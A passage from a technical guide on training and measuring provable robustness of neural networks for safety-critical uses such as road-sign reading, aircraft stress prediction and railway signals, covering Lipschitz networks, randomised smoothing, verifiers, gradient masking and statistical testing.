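| SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
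| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| Adversarial distillation | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, eight years of research have raised proved accuracy by nine points and clean accuracy by ten, but proved accuracy at 8/255 has hardly changed.

Differences of one percentage point between methods mean little. By tuning the older MTL-IBP better, Kaulen and colleagues got 30.7% proved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, above the 28.2% that Melis and colleagues present as a record, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues' figures are also somewhat too high, because they chose settings on the test set, a common practice in the field that they call clearly problematic. When they used a separate validation set instead, every method did worse at 2/255.

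### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the input moves a distance d, the output moves at most L × d. Once the developer knows L, the gap between the two highest class scores gives a safe radius. For Euclidean distances, the rule is

safe radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

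The factor √2 appears because a change can lower the winning score and raise the rival score at the same time. If the scores move a Euclidean distance s, each of the two can move by s/√2, which narrows the gap between them by √2 · s.

If a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 scores a sign 2.1 for "30" and 1.4 for "80", the safe radius is (2.1 − 1.4) / 1.414 = 0.49. With L = 10 and the same scores, it would be 0.049. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that, in general, the radius is inversely proportional to L.

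Ordinary ReLU networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit, usually one far too large to be useful. If each of ten layers has a constant of 3, the limit is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and a score gap of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.0001. The true radius can also be small, even when the network is confident. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose score gap on one CIFAR-10 image is 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network built to have L = 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

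The usual remedy is to give every layer a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is W's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input. Developers can limit it in three ways. They can add a penalty to the loss when W stretches its input, which is simple but doesn't enforce the limit exactly. They can calculate W from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix, for example by dividing a matrix by its largest singular value. Or they can change the update rule so that W always remains a rotation or reflection, which preserves all distances.

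The limit on L is not enough by itself, because a network with L = 1 and tiny score gaps has correct but useless guarantees. The training loss therefore also has to ask for a gap. To get a radius of ε, a developer can add this loss for every training image:

max(0, √2 · L · ε − gap)

Here the gap is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The loss is zero once the gap is large enough for the required radius.

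In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled these networks, which used to be small, to two billion weights. They used the third method and replaced convolutions, the standard pattern detectors in image networks, with shifts of the image's features. On ImageNet, their largest network reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% proved accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 36/255. A previous network with only 86 million weights had reached 52.3% and 40.7% with the help of generated images, so the larger network improved clean accuracy by almost five points but proved accuracy by only half a point.

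Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many current vision models, don't fit this approach easily. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so there is no fixed limit on how much they can magnify a change in the input. Researchers have built modified versions with such a limit, but according to Brau and colleagues, none has guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

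### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts no restrictions on the network's architecture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, run f on each copy, and return the class with the most votes. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

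R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The formula comes from finding the base classifier that is easiest to fool, given those probabilities. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a fraction p_A of the cloud lies on the correct side of the boundary. The boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the cloud's centre, and the attacker has to move the cloud at least that far before half of it is on the wrong side. Any other classifier with the same probabilities is at least as hard to fool.

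Suppose the van's computer makes 10,000 noisy copies of a sign with σ = 0.5, and 9,100 of them come out as "30". The true probability could be slightly below 91%, but the developer can be 99.9% confident that it is at least 90%. No other class can then exceed 10%, and the radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

On a 64-by-64 colour image, this lets an attacker change one value by 163 steps out of 255, or all 12,288 values by about 1.5 steps each.

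Adding more copies increases the radius only slowly. If all 10,000 votes agreed, the radius would be about 1.6, and if all of 100,000 agreed, it would be only 1.9. More noise increases the radius for a given vote, but also makes the vote less certain. Noise as weak as the van's own sensor noise, 0.035, would give a radius of just 0.045 with the same 90%.

The base classifier has to be trained on the same heavy noise, or it can't recognise the copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares training with and without noise on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. Three versions of smoothing had between 10% and 13% proved accuracy without noise in training, about what guessing would achieve, and between 56% and 70% with it.

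The guarantee is statistical, so at 99.9% confidence per image, a developer who calculates radii for 10,000 images should allow for about ten that are too large. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate is too high where security is critical. That seems too strict as a general rule, since regulators already accept stated failure probabilities for other equipment, but the developer has to include this error rate in the safety calculation.

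The guarantee also covers only the voting classifier, not the base network. If the manufacturer calculates the radii with 10,000 votes and then installs a system that runs the network once per image, the guarantee does not apply to the installed system. Choosing the winner takes fewer copies than calculating a radius, but even 100 copies per image would multiply the computing load by 100.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces most of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network. This made the guarantees almost ten times faster to compute. It also raised the reported accuracy at an L1 radius of 3 to 81%, compared with 29% for the best sampling method. Before relying on these figures, a developer would have to show that errors in the approximation cannot make a radius too large.

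Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is a way of limiting a Lipschitz constant. Converting the smoothed probabilities with Φ⁻¹ gives scores that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, for any base network. The gap between two scores can therefore shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ. In the example, the gap is 2.56 and the maximum rate is 4, so the certified radius is 2.56/4 = 0.64, as before.

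### Accuracy, cost and scale

The results below use different budgets, so only rows with the same data and budget are directly comparable. A Euclidean budget of 36/255 is small, since spreading it evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than 1/255. SortNet is a network with a limited Lipschitz constant for L∞ changes.

| Approach | Data | Budget | Clean | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
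| Intervals with distillation | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Lipschitz (SortNet) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Lipschitz (LipNeXt) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz (LipNeXt) | CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Lipschitz (LipNeXt) | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 57% | 37% |

On ImageNet at a budget of 1, the smoothing result from 2019 is still well ahead of the two-billion-weight network from 2026. Since 2019, researchers have improved smoothing by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. A developer who needs a large network and large radii, and can accept a statistical guarantee, should probably start with smoothing.

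Lipschitz networks need by far the least computation for a guarantee, because the scores from a single run already give the radius. Smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, according to Hu and colleagues, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. Networks trained with intervals and attacks run at normal speed, but proving their robustness beforehand takes a long time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify their SABR networks at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and did not change the ranking of the networks' trade-offs. Their study mainly used a standard seven-layer network, and its largest task was Tiny ImageNet.

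All these approaches cost accuracy. The clearest measure comes from Melis and colleagues, whose teacher and student have the same architecture:

| Task and L∞ budget | Clean, teacher | Clean, student | Under attack, teacher | Under attack, student | Proved, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 72.4% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
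| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 42.0% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

On handwritten digits, making robustness provable barely reduces performance. On CIFAR-10, the student is less accurate than the teacher, both on clean images and under attack, but its robustness is known more precisely. At 2/255 the student's true robust accuracy lies between 65.1% and 68.4%, whereas the teacher's could be anywhere up to 72.4%.

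### Aircraft loads and railway signals

Surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow physical calculations, are better suited to robustness proofs than image classifiers because they are much smaller. The aircraft-stress prototype Ducoffe studied has two hidden layers with 165 neurons, and its stability requirement allows each load to vary by 5%.

Interval-style training works here even without classes. A bounding program takes the lowest and highest loads and calculates the lowest and highest stress the network could predict. As in the version trained on attacked loads, the stability loss penalises only what falls outside the permitted band. If the band is 95 to 105 and the calculated range is 93 to 104, the loss penalises only the lower end. The developer adds the stability loss to the ordinary loss for prediction errors.

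Ducoffe tried this on five of the outputs that attacks could most easily push out of their bands, training a separate network for each. The attacks' success rate fell by 5% to 10% compared with earlier models. The result is encouraging but modest, and it doesn't show whether one network could satisfy the requirement for all 81 stresses at once.

For railways, there is a proposal but no measured result. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, illustrates the risk with an attack on a signal classifier. It reports that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. For safety-related uses, it suggests combining a Lipschitz network with attacks. For each image, the network's guaranteed radius would set a lower limit on the true robustness, and a successful attack would set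 an upper limit.

For example, a network with L = 1 might give a red signal a score of 0.9 and green a score of 0.3. The guaranteed radius is then 0.6 / 1.414 = 0.42. If an attack first succeeds at a distance of 0.61, the true radius is between 0.42 and 0.61. A system that requires a radius of 0.3 can use the answer, but one that requires 0.5 needs a slower proof or a human. The network calculates the lower limit in a single run, so the train could make this check for every image.

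This is a sensible use of an imperfect network, but its value depends on how often the fallback is needed. A driver who has to confirm half the signals gets little help. The check also can't catch a stable wrong answer.

### When the loss is worth accepting

A developer should first check whether the provable network still meets the clean-accuracy requirement. In the earlier example, the van's sign reader exceeded that requirement by three points in clear air. The digit classifier lost about half a point of clean accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network lost almost ten. The loss for road signs is probably somewhere in between, so the manufacturer would have to train a network to find out whether it stays within three points.

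The proof must also cover the disturbances in the requirement. A sticker that turns 160 black pixels white has a Euclidean size of √(160 × 3) ≈ 22, over thirty times the radius in the smoothing example. The budgets in the tables are all far too small to cover it, so adversarial training with patches remains the practical choice for the sticker row.

Fog changes pixels by far more than 8/255, but it is more promising because it has so few degrees of freedom. With fog brightness fixed at 0.8, only the share of contrast left at the sign varies, from 38% to 100% at 65 metres. The manufacturer can divide this range into 62 slices of one percentage point each. Within a slice, no pixel moves more than about 1/255 from its value at the midpoint. If the network is provably robust at that L∞ budget around all 62 midpoint images, the proofs together cover every permitted thickness of fog. They don't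 cover the sensor noise in the same row, which is larger than 1/255 and has no fixed maximum, so the manufacturer still has to estimate its effect by testing.

The loss is easiest to justify for a small network whose inputs have known tolerances, such as the stress model. A safety margin can cover a slightly larger average error more easily than a prediction that jumps when a load changes by 5%. The loss is hardest to justify for a large image classifier that faces mostly ordinary errors. If no assessor gives credit for the proof, and the network does worse on clean images and under every attack in the test, the manufacturer knows the product's safety more precisely but has made the product less safe.

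## Measuring the robustness of the trained model

Once training ends, the developer freezes the network and measures how robust it is. The available methods give results with different meanings:

| Method | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: search for a damaging change to each test input | An upper estimate of robust accuracy | A weak attack misses errors, so the estimate is too high |
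| Proof: rule out every damaging change in the perturbation set | A lower estimate of robust accuracy | The program runs out of time, so the estimate is too low, or a rounding error makes a proof wrong |
| Random sampling: draw disturbances from a stated distribution | A failure rate under that distribution | The distribution is unrealistic, or the trials are not independent |

Testing the van's sign reader requires sampling for sensor noise, attacks for stickers, and proofs, which could cover narrow ranges of fog conditions.

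### Upper and lower estimates for 1,000 signs

Suppose a developer has photographs of 1,000 different signs and a small L∞ budget, such as 1/255. The network classifies 960 of the undisturbed photographs correctly. The other 40 already count as errors, because the perturbation set includes the undisturbed photograph.

The developer then runs two attacks on the 960 photographs. One succeeds on 80 and the other on 70, with 40 in common, so together they succeed on 80 + 70 − 40 = 110. A photograph has to survive both attacks to count as robust, which leaves 850. Counting only the more successful attack would have given 880.

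Next, the developer runs a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, on the remaining 850. It finds a proof for 700 and runs out of time on 150.

| Outcome | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Network misreads the undisturbed photograph | 40 |
| An attack succeeds | 110 |
| Undecided | 150 |
| Proved robust | 700 |

The robust accuracy on these photographs is therefore between 70.0% and 85.0%. The network would meet a requirement of 70% and fail one of 90%. Deciding whether it meets a requirement of 80% needs more work on the undecided photographs. Suppose a longer time limit settles 60 of them, with 45 proofs and 15 new damaging changes. The range narrows to between 74.5% and 83.5%, which still doesn't establish whether the network meets the 80% requirement. An assessor should treat that requirement as not shown to be met, since the burden of proof is on the developer who claims the robustness.

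The range applies only to these 1,000 signs. For signs in general, chance variation widens it by about two points at each end, to roughly 72% to 85%.

The developer could also add one random draw of camera noise to each photograph, and the network might then read 955 of them correctly. This is consistent with the upper estimate of 83.5%, because random noise hardly ever matches the changes that an attack finds.

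For a large budget, such as the sticker, proofs are infeasible and only the upper estimate is available. How strongly a failed attack counts as evidence of robustness then depends entirely on how good the attack was.

### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the loss to find input changes that cause errors. In some networks, the gradient doesn't help find these changes even though they exist. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes a fragile network look robust.

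The two-input classifier from the section on adversarial training shows how a gradient-based attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Its score was 2a − b − 0.5, and moving the input from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55) flipped the answer. If the developer adds a "defence" that rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.05, a tiny change to an input no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The developer then records (0.6, 0.4) as robust, even though the classifier still gets (0.45, 0.55) wrong.

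Masking can also arise by accident. If training multiplied all the weights and the bias by 1,000, the original score would rise from 0.3 to 300. The gradient of the logistic loss would shrink to around e⁻³⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, but the boundary between the classes would not move.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed warning signs that a developer can check cheaply:

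| Check | Result that suggests masking |
|---|---|
| Compare a one-step attack with a many-step attack | The one-step attack breaks more images |
| Run an attack that uses only the network's outputs | It breaks more images than the gradient attack |
| Try many random changes of the same size | They reveal errors that the gradient attack missed |
| Raise the budget step by step | Accuracy stops falling |
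| Allow any change at all | Some images still survive |

Every row applies the same reasoning, that an attack with more steps, more information or more perturbation budget should do at least as well as one with less. If the budget lets an attacker turn every image plain grey, no classifier can be right about all of them, so any high score must come from a broken attack. Passing all these checks does not rule out masked gradients, but a network that fails one needs to be tested with a better attack before anyone relies on its score.

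Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six completely and one partly. Against defences like the rounding example, they kept the rounding when running the network but ignored it when calculating the gradient. This restores the gradient in the example, and a single step then reaches (0.45, 0.55). Against defences that change the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

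### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. After 2018, many researchers tested their own defences this way, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. It does suggest that the inventor of a defence is a poor choice of attacker, because the inventor hopes the attack will fail.

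*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the standard test behind the benchmark figures in the section on adversarial training. AutoAttack contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and a random search that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that doesn't change when all the scores grow by the same factor, so the scaling in the example above would not make it fail. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, often by more than ten points.

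AutoAttack has no settings that a developer can get wrong, so it is a good minimum test for an ordinary frozen network under an L∞ or Euclidean budget. It doesn't adapt to unusual defences or test stickers on signs. To test stickers, the van's manufacturer can reuse the patch attack from training, but with many more positions, several hundred PGD steps and several starting points. The manufacturer should also plot the number of signs on which the attack succeeds against the number of steps and restarts. If the attack succeeds on noticeably more signs with ten times as many steps, it has not yet reached its limit and the measured accuracy is too high.

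AI agents are starting to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break defences on their own, given the papers and the code. The agents broke most of the simplified exercises but only a minority of the real published defences. Models have become much better at programming and security work since then, so the result probably understates what agents can do now. A developer can cheaply add an agent to the other attacks, and an assessor could reasonably ask for this. An agent's failure to break the model would not prove that the model is robust.

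### Random sampling and the 3/n rule

Sampling suits disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners. The requirement sets the largest tolerated change in the network's performance for a given strength of disturbance. An engineer applies the disturbance to the test set and compares the network's performance with its performance on undisturbed data. If the change is slightly too large, the engineer can weaken the disturbance until the network passes.

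Weakening the disturbance helps determine how much the network can tolerate. But a pass at a lower strength doesn't meet the original requirement, and the record should show the results at both strengths.

A test on a limited number of inputs also leaves room for luck. Suppose the network fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, and n independent trials produce no failures. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a value of p would make the clean run less than 5% likely, the developer can reject it. The highest value that survives satisfies

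(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the classifier makes no errors on n test signs, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The van's classifier may read at most 1% of speed limit signs as a higher limit, so the manufacturer needs about 300 test signs with no such error. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which means about 470 signs, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/n.

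The same reasoning applies to ordinary accuracy, where some errors are certain. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier classifies at least 95% of signs correctly, the manufacturer can allow at most 38 errors in a test of 1,000 signs, so the measured accuracy has to be at least 96.2%.

The number of tests needed grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls. Showing that a runway detector fails in no more than one approach out of 10,000 takes 30,000 approaches without a failure. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) cites aviation guidance that accepts a probability of 10⁻⁹ per operational hour for the most serious failure conditions. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

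The rule fails when the trials are not independent, which happens easily with images. If a camera takes 30 pictures of each of 100 signs and the network gets all 3,000 right, the rule seems to give a bound of 0.1%. But errors on the same sign tend to occur together, so there may be only 100 independent trials, which would make the bound 3%.

Testing noisy copies of one image has a similar problem. If the model's answer doesn't change on any of 3,000 random copies of one sign, the manufacturer can put the rate of changed answers for that sign below 0.1%, but the result doesn't apply to other signs. Katz and colleagues also draw the changes uniformly from the perturbation set, and real camera noise isn't distributed that way.

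Repeated testing can also undermine the bound. Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 networks, each on a fresh set of 300 signs, and each network has a true failure rate of 1%. A given network has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. If the manufacturer submits that network with its 300 clean results, the bound calculated from them is meaningless. The manufacturer has to test the chosen network again on new signs.

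### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a network, an input and a perturbation set, and either proves the network robust on that set, finds a counterexample, or times out. The leading verifier is α,β-CROWN, which has won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year since 2021. It extends CROWN, the method that bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines.

A small example shows the steps. Two neurons both compute ReLU(x), where x lies between −1 and 1. The output is the first neuron minus the second, minus 0.1, and the answer is safe if the output stays below zero. Because the neurons are identical, the output is always −0.1, but the verifier has to discover this:

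1. It replaces the first neuron with a line that is never below it, (x + 1)/2, and the second with a line that is never above it, αx. Any α from 0 to 1 is allowed. With α = 0 the output could be as high as 0.9, so the proof fails.
2. It adjusts α by gradient steps to get the tightest bound. The best value is 0.5, which lowers the bound to 0.4. The proof still fails.
3. It splits the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x < 0. Within each case, both neurons are exactly straight lines, and the bound is −0.1. Both cases are safe, so the proof is complete.

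The β in the name refers to a further set of adjustable numbers that build each case's assumption, such as x ≥ 0, into the bounds. In a real network, thousands of neurons may need splitting. The program chooses those that seem most useful to split, works on many cases at once on a graphics processor, and drops each case once its bound is good enough.

Every split can double the number of cases, so users must set a time limit. In VNN-COMP, the limits for all checks in a benchmark can total at most six hours. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, gave 116 seconds to each of 186 checks on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Le and Cao chose five minutes per image for their experiment on seeds because the number of problems that α,β-CROWN solved in the competition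 had levelled off by then.

Covering every permitted thickness of fog takes 62 proofs per sign. With a limit of five minutes per proof, testing 850 signs could take up to about 183 days on one graphics processor, although easy proofs take only seconds. A developer should report the time limit and the number of undecided inputs along with the proved accuracy, because low proved accuracy can mean either that the network is fragile or that the time limit was too short.

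Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples for α,β-CROWN in the main track, with one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and nnenum had 58. The real number of errors could be higher, because the true answer to most problems is unknown and a false proof is usually discovered only when another program finds a counterexample. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to write out proofs that a separate program can check. Until that is routine, running two unrelated verifiers is a sensible precaution.

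### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about the network in the product, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different scores.

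Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x grows. With 32-bit numbers, however, it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing is therefore false for the actual software.

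An attacker can exploit such differences. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 with a verifier that in theory always finds the right answer. They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then found the change that came closest to fooling the network and added tiny random variations, about one part in five million, until rounding errors changed the network's answer. Using 64 images and five ways of running the same network, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The method with the largest rounding errors, a fast shortcut for graphics processors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

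Jia and Rinard prepared images at the very edge of what the verifier could prove, so this is not the error rate to expect on ordinary images. But an attacker can prepare such images too. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of proving robustness at a slightly larger budget than the requirement, because it guarantees nothing. They are right, though the margin should still prevent most accidental errors. A better solution is to use a network with coarsely rounded weights and activations, so that the verifier and the product can calculate exactly the same numbers. Another is to use a verifier that accounts for rounding. PyRAT's developers say that their verifier, which came third in 2026, does this, but its proofs would still have to match the way the product runs the network.

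The competition has had the same problem. In 2025, the organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored everything twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. But a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem, so a proof and a counterexample for the same image can both be correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the verifier gets its points, but Ladner and colleagues don't count the result as evidence against another program's proof.

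In principle, engineers could avoid the mismatch by verifying the network's program code directly, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. This rules out general-purpose tools as an easy replacement for specialised verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, but because the tested tools are made for ordinary programs, the result is little evidence about the specialised ones.

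For now, a developer should verify the exact network that goes into the product, after any compression, and run every counterexample on the product's own hardware. The developer should also measure how far the scores differ between that hardware and the verifier's computer. A proof with a score gap much larger than this difference is far safer than one that only just succeeds.

### Measuring an aircraft damage detector

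The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) tried several of these methods on a network that finds dents in photographs of aircraft. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the study for EASA. The network is a version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, with more than 21 million weights. It draws a box around each suspected dent and gives the box a class and a score for how likely it is to contain an object.

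For the proofs, the engineers used Saimple, a commercial tool that calculates outer bounds on the network's outputs. They took 48 test images containing 105 boxes, 61 of which the network had classified correctly. In an area slightly larger than each box, they let every pixel value vary by one step up or down. Even a 50 by 50 pixel area with a single value per pixel then has 3²⁵⁰⁰ possible images, far too many to test one by one. Each analysis took about 30 minutes.

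All 105 boxes were provably stable, including the 44 that were wrong. Only 58% were both correct and stable, which is the more useful figure for a safety case. The bounds were also about a hundred times wider for boxes with an object score below 0.5 than for those above 0.9, so the low-scoring boxes are probably the first to fail under larger changes. The engineers could not check this because the bounds became too loose to be informative for changes larger than about one step.

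They then tested the detector on 522 images with blur, motion blur, noise and extra brightness at strengths from 0 to 9. Performance on one kind of dent collapsed at most strengths of blur. Performance on the other kind also dropped sharply but levelled off at a mean average precision of around 30%. Performance did not hold up on either kind under motion blur or extra brightness. The consortium suggested more varied training data as a remedy.

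These results are hard to combine into one argument. To speed up the proofs, the engineers replaced the network's activation function with a simpler one, but they ran the noise tests on the original network. The two versions behave quite differently. On undisturbed images, the simplified one had an average precision of 80% on one kind of dent and 15% on the other, compared with 52% and 67% for the original. The proofs also cover only changes of one step in 255, while the weakest motion blur tested smears the image over ten pixels, so neither set of results shows how the detector copes with a slightly shaky camera.

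The consortium had more success with ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. Using nnenum, the engineers checked ten safety properties over whole regions of flight conditions instead of small areas around test points. They proved seven of the properties and found counterexamples to the other three. In *MLEAP Final Report*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues note that for most networks, current methods can verify robustness only locally. For the dent detector, even a perfect set of proofs would therefore cover only the neighbourhoods of the test photographs, so the choice of photographs matters as much as the choice of verifier.

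## Showing that training caused the gain

A network may pass its robustness tests because of robustness training, but also because of extra photographs, a lucky random seed or a weak attack. Schweighofer and colleagues describe what TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue, in development since 2019, requires for adversarial examples. The developer works out how someone could attack the system, considers which defences are feasible, and tests the model with current attack algorithms. If the developer has used a specific defence, such as robustness training, "the additional robustness arising from this defense has to be assessed".

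That sentence does not specify what to compare with what, but a developer can apply the catalogue's general rules for performance claims to a difference between two networks as well as to a single score. These rules call for a precise description of the application domain, including how to draw test inputs from it; minimum requirements based on risk; and a statistical test on independently drawn inputs.

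### One network or the technique in general

A developer who reports a gain could be making either of these claims:

- This network is more robust than its baseline.
- This technique reliably makes networks of this kind more robust.

The claim about the network concerns two frozen sets of weights, so if the attacks are fixed, chance enters only through the choice of test inputs. The claim about the technique concerns every network the recipe could produce, so the developer has to train repeatedly. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Their statistical method is for people who control the training, and they say it doesn't apply to finished models, such as ones bought from a supplier.

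If the new network beats its baseline by six points, it is more robust than the baseline. Claiming that the technique caused the gain takes more evidence, because with another seed the technique might have made no difference.

The manufacturer mainly needs the network delivered in the van on sale to meet its requirement. The claim about the technique matters if the manufacturer plans to retrain the network every year on new signs and expects the same benefit each time, or if it wants credit for the training method. EASA's objective LM-11, on the stability of the learning algorithm, also concerns what happens when training is repeated.

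### Designing the comparison

The baseline should differ from the new network only in the robustness technique. Suppose the van's manufacturer has switched to adversarial training with patches and also collected 20,000 new photographs. The old network read 40% of stickered signs correctly, and the new one reads 88%. The baseline, trained in the ordinary way on the enlarged collection, reads 52%. The photographs account for 12 points of the improvement and adversarial training for 36.

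The split can depend on the order of the changes, so the manufacturer could also try adversarial training on the old photographs alone. If that network reads 70%, adversarial training added 30 points without the new photographs and 36 with them. Experiments that add or remove one ingredient at a time are called ablations.

Both networks need the same architecture, software and hardware. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results when they ran the same training code on different models of graphics processor and different versions of a software library.

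They also need the same tuning effort, which may require different settings. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods, mostly fast forms of adversarial training. On each dataset, every method used the same architecture, number of passes and learning-rate schedule, with no outside data. Pan and Yao chose the final weights on a held-out validation set and ran three seeds per method. This design isolates the algorithm, but it favours methods that suit the shared settings. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) instead tuned each method's settings separately.

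A developer should tune both networks, because the baseline represents what the developer could have built without the technique. The settings can matter as much as the technique. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang et al., 2020) found that a slightly different weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. A simple rule is to give both networks the same number of trials on the validation set.

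Equal compute is harder to arrange. Adversarial training takes much longer per pass, so the two networks can't match in both number of passes and total compute. The manufacturer can train the baseline until its validation score stops improving, then report the compute each network used.

The manufacturer must test each network with attacks generated against that network's own weights. Reusing adversarial stickers made against the baseline on the new network would mostly measure whether the two networks share errors. The attacks on both networks should use the same number of steps, restarts and patch positions. The manufacturer should also add attacks adapted to anything unusual in either network, because gradient masking only in the new network would look like a gain. Nobody should use the test signs until all the networks are frozen.

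The report of the comparison has to include clean accuracy, since research papers often leave out what an ordinary network would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched 184 of the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were between 3.5 and 17.5 points less accurate on clean images, depending on the benchmark. The loss also depended heavily on the baseline. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it averaged 7.6 points against similar architectures and 12.0 points against the best ordinary network.

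Bunzel took the scores for ordinary networks from published sources, and about half of the matches used a related architecture because no score existed for the exact one. An incorrect published score can distort such a comparison. One robust network seemed 21 points more accurate than its baseline until Bunzel corrected the figure for an ordinary ResNet-18. A developer can avoid this by training its own baseline.

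### Testing the delivered network against its baseline

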